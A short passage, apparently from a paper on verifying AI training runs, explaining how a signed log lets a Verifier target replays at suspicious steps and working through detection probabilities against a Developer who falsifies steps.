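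The signed log helps replay in return. It fixes which batch belongs to each step before the Verifier chooses steps to replay, and it marks suspicious steps, such as those after a restart, those that skipped an update and those on a machine with weak evidence. Suppose 10,000 of 500,000 steps are suspicious, the Developer falsified 50 of these, and the Verifier can replay 5,000 steps. If the Verifier chooses them at random from the whole run, it catches the Developer about 40% of the time. If it chooses 4,000 of them from the suspicious steps, it checks 40% of those and almost certainly finds a falsified one.

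The remaining 1,000 replays cover only 0.2% of the ordinary steps, so a Developer able to make a false step look ordinary would rather cheat there. That would require a stolen key or a flaw in the measured software. Someone who has either and needs only one false step would probably still succeed if the replays were spread evenly across all steps, because the log would show nothing unusual and the replays would catch the step only 1% of the time.
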